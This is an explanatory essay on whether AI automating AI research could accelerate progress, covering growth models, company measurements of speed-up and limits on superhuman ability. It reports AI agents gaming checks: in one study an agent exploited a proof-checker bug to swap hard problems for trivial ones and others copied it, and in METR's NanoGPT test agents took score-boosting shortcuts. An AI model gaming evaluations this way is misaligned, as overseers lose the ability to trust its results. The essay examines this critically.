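Researchers usually combine the two exponents into one number, r = a/b. A value above 1 means acceleration, and the two worked cases have values of 1.2 and 0.8. When software improves at a steady rate, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if software efficiency doubles every year and research effort doubles every 18 months, r is 1.5.

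Forethought collects Epoch AI's estimates from several kinds of software:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Learning from trial and error with less data | 1.6 |
| Solving logical formulas | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method of finding the best plan under constraints | 1.1 |

The estimate for computer vision, which Eth and Davidson consider the most relevant of the five, could plausibly be from 0.8 to 2.4. They think these figures leave out some progress, such as better prompting and entirely new abilities, and put r for AI software at about 1 to 4. After allowing for a fixed stock of chips, they lower this to about 0.5 to 2. Within that range, progress could either accelerate rapidly or slow markedly.

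Ho and Whitfill criticise the data behind such estimates. Researchers often measure research effort by counting published papers, but ideas spread between fields. Language models, for example, use a technique that came largely from computer vision, so a count of papers about language omits the work that produced that technique.

They also make an estimate from OpenAI's growth after 2022. Its computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They weight computing power at two thirds, roughly its share of research spending, which puts growth in total research effort at about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency tripled each year. The ratio of these two growth rates on a logarithmic scale gives an r of about 0.96, slightly below the threshold. This method also leaves out academic research that OpenAI benefits from but does not pay for. If academic research grew more slowly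 than OpenAI's, the true value of r would be higher.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop of AI improving AI can sustain itself if a model one point better on Epoch's index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Gaining that point takes about 17% more effective compute. They roughly estimate that the productivity gain in recent years has been 9% per point, based on a speed-up that Anthropic's engineers reported themselves and that is probably too high. The loop therefore seems too weak to sustain acceleration so far, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger.

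Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, distinguish feedback loops through software, chip technology and chip production. Better AI can design better chips and help build more of them, but both take longer than changing software because they require manufacturing.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In their model, growth becomes explosive if all the loops together outweigh diminishing returns, even if the software loop alone would not. Their simple simulation, which automates all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, reaches a singularity within six years.

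This result shows that modest automation elsewhere can have a large effect. It is less useful for predicting dates, because it assumes that software research is already fully automated and its growth rates depend on uncertain estimates. A reader of Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* complains that precise-looking results in this field can hide guesswork, and that some inputs were guesses by five laboratory employees. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) acknowledges that the evidence is preliminary and sometimes mixed, but finds that it points to a possible radical acceleration.

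### When ideas get harder to find

Computer chips are the best-known example of diminishing returns in research. Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that keeping up this pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If AI research gets harder in the same way, adding researchers might not accelerate progress at all.

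Genewein and colleagues reply that artificial researchers are much easier to multiply than human ones. A company could run 18 times as many within hours by diverting computers from other work. Otherwise, reaching that number would take about 15 months if effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year. That growth includes rising spending on hardware. With better chips and algorithms alone, at the rates in the previous section, it would take about two years.

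The reply shows that AI could supply researchers quickly, but faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Acceleration therefore depends on r, the number of doublings of progress that each doubling of research effort produces, and the history of chips supports acceleration. An 18-fold increase in researchers is just over four doublings, and the number of components on a chip doubled about 20 times over four decades, so r is nearly 5. Forethought gives similar values for computing hardware, about 7 over the long run and 5 for the graphics chips that AI uses, but warns that they may be somewhat too high.

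Chip research can therefore get much harder and still have returns well above 1. Those returns did not cause an explosion because better chips did not automatically produce more researchers, as better AI software would. But AI software probably has lower returns than chips, so the chip example does not show whether AI would cause an explosion.

### Experiments need chips as well as researchers

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, and making more copies of a researcher does not provide more computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development computation went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

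A fixed supply of computing power for experiments can turn acceleration into a slowdown. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if this computing power makes up two thirds of research effort, the effective value of r falls to a third of its size. In the accelerating example above, a would fall from 0.6 to 0.2 while b stayed at 0.5, and the first three doublings would take 12, 14.8 and 18.2 months.

That calculation assumes that extra thinking can partly make up for fewer experiments. If it cannot, progress depends only on computing power for experiments, and more AI researchers add nothing. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far extra thinking can replace experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

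Forethought offers several replies. More efficient software also reduces the computation each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. If the computation needed for a useful experiment fell as fast as software improved, research effort would again rise in proportion to S, and the acceleration would return. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation.

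These savings depend on whether a discovery made with a small model still works with a large one. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many recent advances in algorithms help large models more than small ones. Researchers may have made those advances because growing computing power let them work on larger models. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have to keep searching at a scale where others had already found the easy improvements.

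Large training runs also take months, but developers can shorten them as software improves. After a 30-fold gain in efficiency, for example, a developer could train a model in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. Forethought therefore expects training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

Some research steps also have to happen in order. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that standard growth models assume any number of researchers can usefully work in parallel, so that doubling them always speeds up progress by the same proportion. This assumption becomes less plausible as the number grows from thousands to billions, because even a billion researchers have to wait for an experiment's result if they need it to plan the next one. The article still concludes that a technological explosion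 is probable.

Jones (2025) identifies three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. If AI instantly does the work that used to take nine tenths of a project's time, but the rest takes as long as before, the project finishes ten times faster. AI could then shorten the project further only by taking over some of the remaining work.

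### Whether acceleration would last

According to Genewein and colleagues, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that sustained acceleration is a strong assumption. The worked cases keep a and b fixed, although both could change as software improves. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to turn any such acceleration into an S-shaped curve well before it approaches infinity.

Forethought accepts that r must eventually fall to zero, because there is a limit to what a given set of chips can do. But nothing suggests that this limit is just above human level. Even a temporary acceleration could transform AI's position relative to people. In the accelerating case, software would become a thousand times more efficient if the acceleration lasted seven and a half years.

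An acceleration could also end long before it reaches any physical limit. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which AI can improve only one part of the training process. If two parts each use half the computation and AI makes one a million times more efficient, the total computation falls by only about half. Progress looks impressive for a while and then almost stops, unless AI learns to improve the other part too.

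Their model also separates the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter in the rest of the economy. AI needs only the narrow ones to improve AI. It could quickly get better at writing faster code while improving slowly at work that is hard to check, such as choosing a company's strategy. Its lead over people would then grow very fast in some fields but not much in general.

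Narrow progress can spread, however. A system trying to raise its scores might discover how to make models learn new skills from far fewer examples, which would help in almost every field. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, and the uneven results on real problems also suggest this.

### How to tell whether a new system is better

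AI can repeatedly improve AI only if a person or an automatic test can identify which changes are improvements. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. If the test is flawed, the developer may select systems that exploit the flaw and use them to build the next generation. Above human level, people can no longer compare an AI's answers with their own and may not be able to check them quickly enough.

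A study by Paglieri and colleagues, which Genewein and colleagues describe, shows how research by groups of AI agents can go wrong. A group of agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents learned the trick and used it on problems they had not solved. Some agents objected, tried to warn the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

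The group's scores rose but its mathematics did not improve, even though mathematics has some of the most reliable checks of any field. This is only one case, and researchers can fix a bug once they find it, but they would have less time to do so if AI were rapidly improving AI.

Genewein and colleagues suggest two kinds of solution. AI could create new tests automatically, for example by having systems compete to set problems that others cannot solve. Developers could also judge systems by open-ended results such as scientific discoveries. Such results are harder to fake, but they are rare and can take years, so relying on them would slow the loop down. A loop that relied on quick automatic checks would mostly improve the abilities those checks measure.

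### Slowing the loop on purpose

Governments and companies may also decide to slow AI development. For example, companies could agree to wait 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

In the growth model, a fixed wait sets a minimum time between generations. If each generation doubled software efficiency, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four doublings a year, or a 16-fold improvement, however large a was compared with b. Doubling times could then not keep shrinking, but the maximum rate would still be much faster than the threefold annual improvement of recent years. Companies could also exceed that maximum by making each generation a larger improvement.

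Slower growth in computing power is easier to enforce, and some slowing is already happening without any law on AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But limits on chips would do much less to slow an acceleration that comes from software, so Forethought proposes that companies measure their software progress, report it to trusted outsiders, and agree not to exceed a certain pace, such as five times the recent one, without extra safeguards.

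Genewein and colleagues doubt that countries will easily coordinate on such agreements, since each may fear that its rivals will continue. Political reactions could still affect the pace of progress without a lasting agreement. Forethought compares them to COVID-19 restrictions, which governments tightened when infections rose and relaxed when infections fell. If governments treated AI the same way, progress could stay close to a steady exponential even though the technology allowed it to accelerate.

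## Measured effects of AI on AI research

The growth models depend on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the research behind the next one. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published measurements of how AI affects their own research, and METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining its data. The results range from eight times as much code to no significant speed-up, largely because they measure different things.

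### Why ten times faster coding is not ten times faster progress

Four quantities are easy to confuse:

- the share of code that AI writes
- the time a researcher saves on the same work
- the amount of research the whole laboratory completes
- the pace at which its models become more capable

Suppose a researcher spends 30% of a 40-hour week on coding, and AI makes coding ten times faster. Twelve hours of coding shrink to 1.2, but the other 28 hours of work stay the same:

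speed-up = 1 / (0.7 + 0.3 / 10) = 1.37

Even if AI now writes nearly all the code, the whole job becomes only about 1.4 times faster. If coding took no time at all, the figure would be 1.43. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* applies it to AI research. Even a hundredfold speed-up of some parts of the research could barely change the overall pace if the other parts are hard to automate.

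The gain shrinks again for the laboratory as a whole, because its researchers share a limited number of chips. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa uses Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that research output grows roughly as researchers' speed to the power 0.55 when computing power stays fixed. By that estimate, making researchers 1.37 times as fast increases the laboratory's output to 1.19 times its previous level.

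At Genewein and colleagues' rates, better algorithms triple effective compute each year, while hardware and spending multiply it by another 3.75. If only algorithmic progress speeds up, capability will therefore speed up by less than algorithms do.

| Quantity | Change in the example |
|---|---|
| Speed of coding | 10 times |
| Speed of a researcher's whole job | 1.37 times |
| Research the laboratory completes | 1.19 times |
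| Pace of capability gains | 1.09 times |

The last row assumes that each doubling of effective compute adds the same number of points to a capability index. Different assumptions would change every row after the first, but the gain would usually still shrink from one row to the next.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, an increase that Anthropic calls "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

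Kwa estimated how much eight times as much code would speed up research. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that a line of code is worth as much as before. A standard economic formula gives a speed-up of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

That is more than Amdahl's law would give, because the formula allows for changes in what researchers do. If every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, researchers who had spent half their time on each could at most double their code output, however fast coding became. An eightfold rise means they have moved toward work that uses more code. For example, they may run an extra analysis instead of spending an afternoon deciding whether it is worth running.

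But a line of code may be worth less than before. In an earlier METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote 1.22 to 2.57 times as much code for the same kind of task. Making code easier to write also encourages people to do less important work. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that an engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says this kind of work would not have happened without AI, so it was probably worth much less than four years of an engineer's time.

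If AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of it has almost no value, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 2.7-fold, and Kwa's formula gives a speed-up of about 1.6. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, but some of his colleagues at METR think he relies too heavily on one measure.

### What researchers think they save

Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams in March, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed a survey in the company's February risk report and concluded that the results provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

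A controlled trial gives good reason to distrust developers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up. In early 2025, METR studied 16 experienced open-source developers working on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

The trial shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping them. It does not show that AI slows researchers down today, because the models were much weaker than today's, many of the developers had little practice with the tools, and they knew their projects well enough that AI had less to add.

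In a follow-up, METR (2026) found that newer models probably do speed developers up, with estimated speedups of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thinks these estimates are too low because developers who expected AI to help them a lot were less likely to join a trial that required them to do some tasks without it. Random assignment can't correct for this, since it only makes the comparison fair among those who take part. This kind of trial therefore becomes less reliable as AI becomes more useful.

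METR turned to a survey, which is cheaper but depends on people's own estimates. METR (2026) asked about the speed and the value of work separately, because someone who finishes three times as many tasks may be adding tasks of little value.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, combines several kinds of evidence to estimate how much AI speeds up coding at the leading companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, put the speed-up at about two in mid-2026. The group tracks the speed-up minus one, which is the part AI adds. In Anthropic's surveys, the speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the added part grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3.

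The growth rate estimated from the surveys would be right if employees had always exaggerated the added part of the speed-up by the same factor, but too high if they exaggerated more as the models improved. Kokotajlo assumes that the added part doubles every five months, much slower than the growth rate estimated from the surveys. The group expects that once the speed-up reaches about 20, a company would rather give up its human programmers than its AI, and it uses this threshold in forecasts that give dates.

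### More agents and more experiments at OpenAI

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI added up how long its agents ran, not what they produced, so an agent's eight hours count as a full workday whether it reaches a dead end or finishes a week's work. The figure therefore does not support the description in Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) of three days of research output for each day people work.

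The number of experiments per researcher is closer to a measure of output. In August it was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot, and OpenAI has not separated the effect of AI from the effect of more computing power.

Chips remain scarce. When OpenAI restricted work on its new Astra model in August, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59% in a week. Experiments on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. A lab with so many experiments waiting for chips would probably gain less from faster coding than its researchers' time savings suggest.

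People also still direct much of the work. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. When OpenAI sorted its agents' work using Epoch AI's list of more than sixty tasks in AI research, high-level planning made up only a tiny share. Faster planning therefore cannot yet explain much of any acceleration. The small share doesn't prove that agents plan badly, because researchers may prefer to do the planning themselves.

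### Solving a set problem and choosing the next one

AI does best when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns that these multiples depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so they do not measure how much faster real training becomes.

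METR's test with NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as quickly as possible, suggests that a large gain on fresh code doesn't carry over to code that experts have already improved. Competitors had already put in about $250,000 worth of effort. According to The Decoder, the AI agents' contributions were comparable to only a few thousand dollars' worth, and most were minor adjustments to settings. The agents also tried shortcuts that improved the test result but would have been useless in practice. METR used older models, the newest of them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the result may understate what AI can do now.

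In an Anthropic experiment, teams of Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers working for about a week had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's result and the best possible one. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. They proposed and tested all their own ideas, which is a case of creative strategy in research. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

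Choosing the next step in research is harder to score. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

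However, the researchers had made a mistake in all those cases. At 127 other moments, when their choice had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, a model with these win rates would lose to the researchers overall, 42% to 58%. The trend is still impressive, but it is clearer evidence that models are getting better at correcting researchers' mistakes than that they are overtaking researchers' judgement. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) also answers no, based on Epoch AI's early tests of innovation.

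### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The article also reported that DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that DeepMind attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

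On November 29 Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the development of the Gemini models, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in Google DeepMind's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). According to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026), AI helps researchers design models, generate training data and find bugs, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without people.

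Both statements can be true. As ideas get harder to find, AI may have supplied the extra research effort needed to keep the index rising at its old rate, which would make AI a major factor in the gains even without any acceleration. A speed-up could also be too small to show in the index. In the example at the start of this section, tenfold faster coding raised the pace of capability gains by only 9%, which would be very hard to see in the scores of a few models. Four releases in five weeks show a faster launch schedule, which can come from releasing several versions of similar technology.

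DeepMind has given different explanations of why recent models are better. In October, according to Decrypt, it credited computing power and organisation for Argon's unusually high score, while in November Kavukcuoglu emphasised self-improvement. There had been three more releases by then, so the situation may have changed, but seven weeks is a short time for that. A company also has reasons to sound cautious in a safety report and confident in an interview about its products. The October finding is better evidence because a measured trend supports it, while Kavukcuoglu did not estimate how fast progress would have been without AI.

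### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025. This is the most direct outside measurement of how fast the models are improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff working at Anthropic, equal to about two and a half full-time people, held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

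Scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index rose 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

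METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. If the pace of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's recent improvements. Those improvements would then have made progress about 1.7 times faster. Kwa's formulas give a similar figure, 1.77, for the effect of eight times as much code, but he compares today's researchers with researchers who have no AI, so the two figures agree partly by coincidence.

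Several things could bias METR's estimate. The earlier period may have been unusually slow, and models now score close to the maximum on some tests. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far it applies to broader ability. METR took no payment, but it depends on Anthropic for access and acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect that access. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

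In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in the private version of the report was just below 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

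Many informed people had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up. This makes wishful thinking a less likely explanation for METR's result. But AI still could not make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, so people remained involved.

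### What the start of a widening lead would look like

Progress must keep accelerating if AI's improvements to AI are to widen its lead over people faster and faster. Anthropic's index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has risen by about 29 a year since. If it keeps rising by 29 a year, AI gave research a single large boost. If it instead rises by 40 points next year and 55 the year after, without faster growth in computing power or staff, each improvement in AI is probably speeding up the next.

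One year of faster progress is not enough to show whether progress sped up once or is continuing to accelerate. Epoch AI tests for acceleration by fitting several kinds of curve to capability scores, including a straight line, a line that bends once, and curves that keep getting steeper. The last two can fit equally well until several more generations of models are released.

Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for a self-sustaining loop of AI improving AI research at a 15% gain in research productivity for each extra point on Epoch's index. They roughly estimate the gain so far at 9% per point. If a laboratory measured gains above 15% per point for several models in a row, using something more reliable than employees' own estimates, it would have good evidence that the loop could sustain itself before this was visible in the index.

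For the lead to become general, AI would also have to get better at choosing research directions. A laboratory could test this by dividing chips at random between projects chosen by people and projects chosen by AI, then comparing how much each group improves the next model. DeepMind already has some of what this test would need. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, DeepMind's agents control part of the laboratory's computing budget and decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini. DeepMind has not said what share of the budget they control.

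## How much better than people a machine could be

However fast AI improves, its lead over people can grow only on tasks with headroom, which is the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance. Noughts and crosses has no headroom, because a careful player can always draw, even against a superintelligence. Chess programs have passed the best human rating by hundreds of points and are still improving, so chess has plenty. A forecast that AI's general lead will keep growing therefore depends on how many important tasks resemble chess.

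### The case that people are already near the limit

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think relatively few tasks leave machines much room to outperform people. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to have profound effects, but gradually, as electricity did. Modern people have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but can do far more because they have better knowledge and tools, which Narayanan and Kapoor count as part of human ability. They include AI among those tools and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use it.

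They think speed is the most important limit on people. Chess rewards fast calculation, so a person who teams up with a chess program can hardly do better than accept its moves. Most work does not need such speed. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan distinguishes three kinds of limits: computational limits, as in chess; intrinsic limits, as in writing; and limits of knowledge, as in medical research. Faster thinking alone cannot remove a limit of knowledge, because a researcher who does not know whether a drug works has to test it.

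Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. Their reason is that both tasks have a high irreducible error, meaning error that remains even with the best possible method because the outcome is partly random.

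The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, makes this precise. It is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability p and the forecaster says q, the average score is:

average score = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is the irreducible error, and the second is the forecaster's own error. Suppose candidates in a certain position win 70% of the time and a forecaster gives them 60%. The average score is 0.22, of which 0.21 is irreducible, so even the most intelligent machine imaginable could improve on it by only 0.01.

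But an error is irreducible only for a given amount of information. If a new kind of poll could divide those elections into two equal groups, one with a 90% chance of victory and the other with a 50% chance, the irreducible error would fall to 0.17. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), where they answer their critics. They expect better data and training to improve forecasts, perhaps with help from AI. But they claim that the calculation is fairly simple once the data are available, so expert teams with ordinary software can forecast almost as well as the data allow. If so, a machine could forecast much better than people only if it had information that people could not get.

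### Replies, and the evidence since

In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the writer Scott Alexander and his colleagues agree that randomness limits some tasks, but see no reason why the limit should be at human level. They point out that people have repeatedly broken records for forecasting. In 1980, an observer might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later found "superforecasters" who did better, and then teams and methods of weighting their forecasts did better still. They argue that treating the current record as the limit is like clocking the fastest human runner and concluding that nothing can go faster. They concede that forecasting may have less room left for improvement than, for example, energy generation.

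Alexander's team also argues that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so human brains are unlikely to be ideal for it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this does not address their claim, because they do not define human ability by biology. People broke each forecasting record with better methods and tools, which fits their view.

*AI is not normal technology* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that people predicted the shapes of proteins with about 40% accuracy, while DeepMind's program AlphaFold reached about 90%. People had plateaued well below the best possible performance, even with computers. A long period without human progress is therefore weak evidence that a task leaves no room for improvement.

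The same essay objects that Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison is true by construction, because if people may use the latest AI, every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in people. The objection is fair against the general claim about intelligence. It is weaker against the prediction, which allows people only simple automated tools, because AI could then clearly win.

AI has not clearly beaten people at forecasting yet. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that it would not do meaningfully better than they do. The essay says this prediction is already failing, and cites an extrapolation by the Forecasting Research Institute in which AI matches the best human forecasters by mid-2027. On Metaculus's questions, the best bots drew level with professionals in 2026. But a tie is compatible with the prediction, because the bots may have reached the limit or may be on their way past the professionals.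 If the scores stay level for several years while AI improves at other tasks, there is probably little room to forecast better than professionals do, but the prediction is wrong if the bots pull steadily ahead.

The evidence on persuasion is less relevant. The essay cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than people in most one-to-one debates when it could personalise its arguments. But listeners lose nothing by changing their opinion in a debate. Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised tests with so little at stake, including one in which participants were persuaded to give a £20 bonus to charity. An AI that wins debates may be no better than a skilled fraudster at getting people to hand over their savings, and researchers could hardly test this ethically.

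Narayanan and Kapoor still defended their framework in 2026. In their newsletter that May, they and several colleagues questioned Google's claim that AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900 (Kapoor and Narayanan 2026). Students often build simple operating systems, so the agents might have copied public code. But they accepted the "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. This does not weaken their argument about how far machines could surpass people, because an agent that works for longer does not make an election less random.

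### Chance, chaos, hardness and waiting

The simplest limit on a machine's advantage over people is chance. Neither a child nor a superintelligence, guessing before the toss, can predict a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run. A machine that filmed the coin in the air and measured its spin might do better, but only because it had more information.

In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, the future is not random, but small errors of measurement grow until they ruin the forecast. If errors double every T days, the error after t days is:

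error = initial error × 2^(t / T)

Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every eight hours. An error then grows eightfold in a day, so each extra day of useful forecast needs measurements eight times as precise. Measurements a thousand times as precise would add only 3.3 days. The precision needed grows exponentially with the length of the forecast, and greater intelligence cannot change the rate at which the errors double. Genewein and colleagues therefore list the finite precision of measurements among the limits on superintelligence. Weather forecasters have not yet reached this limit, since DeepMind's hurricane model recently gained about a day on earlier models.

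Other problems have exact answers that take too long to calculate. If the only sure way to find the best plan is to try every combination of n yes-or-no choices, there are 2^n combinations to try. A computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more choices in the same time. Perfect chess requires a search of this kind that is too large to finish, so Genewein and colleagues conclude that even a superintelligence will not play provably perfect chess.

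However, computational hardness often matters little in practice. Hardness results usually describe the hardest possible version of a problem, but the versions people encounter tend to have patterns that a good method can use. An approximate answer is also often enough. A chess program only needs better moves than its opponent's, and a delivery company only needs a route close to the shortest. Hardness is a firmer barrier when a nearly correct answer is useless, such as when guessing the secret key to an encrypted file.

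Good approximations can also leave little room for improvement. If the delivery company's software already finds routes 3% longer than the shortest possible, no machine can shorten them by more than about 3%. But Genewein and colleagues explain that for many problems nobody can calculate in advance how good an approximation is possible, so researchers have to find the methods and run them. Assumptions about how hard a problem is can also be wrong, as the new algorithm for 3SUM showed.

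Some processes take time however fast a machine thinks. A clinical trial that must follow patients for five years takes five years, and nobody can simulate the human body precisely enough to skip it. A better strategist can still choose better trials. If people would need ten such trials in a row to find a treatment and a machine needed two, the machine would finish in ten years instead of 50. Any machine would need at least one trial, so it could be at most ten times faster than people at this task unless it found a substitute for the trial.

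Genewein and colleagues add physical limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy that some computation requires, and logical limits, such as questions that no program can answer. They admit that these limits help little in predicting specific abilities. Nobody can work out from the limits alone whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

### Whether AI can form new concepts

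The way developers train AI might also impose a ceiling. Alexander Lerchner, one of the DeepMind paper's authors, hypothesizes an "abstraction barrier", in which systems trained mainly on human writing may be unable to form basic concepts that people have not already formed. They could still combine existing concepts faster than any person and remember far more of them, so their superhuman results would come from speed and memory.

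Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier by imagining a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only scientific knowledge from before Isaac Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. In 2025, Demis Hassabis suggested the easier test of giving an AI the information Einstein had in the early 1900s and seeing whether it could produce general relativity. He thought that AI in 2025 clearly could not.

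The thought experiment lacks a human comparison, because no individual went from pre-Newtonian knowledge to general relativity. That took generations of scientists more than 200 years, and they could make new observations. A fairer comparison would give a large group of AI systems telescopes, laboratories and time. Nobody can run the original experiment, because far too little text survives from before Newton to train a modern model.

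Lerchner argues on philosophical grounds that symbols have meaning only because a being with experiences connects them to the physical world, so computation alone cannot discover new basic concepts. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which defends Lerchner's reasoning, stresses that its main target is the idea that systems such as language models could be conscious. The argument's bearing on discovery is less clear, because a system with no experiences might still find a useful new concept by testing which descriptions best predict its sensor readings.

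Genewein and colleagues also describe a more practical argument by N. Lawrence. People can process far more information than they can take in or pass on, so they have to compress their experience into concepts. Computers exchange data so quickly that they may never need to, and so might not develop the ability to form concepts. Training on human writing seems to give models at least some grasp of human concepts, but that may not help them form new ones.

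AI's recent discoveries fit the hypothesis, but they also make the barrier look less restrictive. The Riemann proof and the 3SUM algorithm mostly combined existing ideas. Genewein and colleagues list other results, including a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups. In each case people had posed the question and supplied the concepts needed to answer it, but had not found the answer without AI. If many hard problems are like this, a machine that only recombined human concepts could still be far ahead of people.

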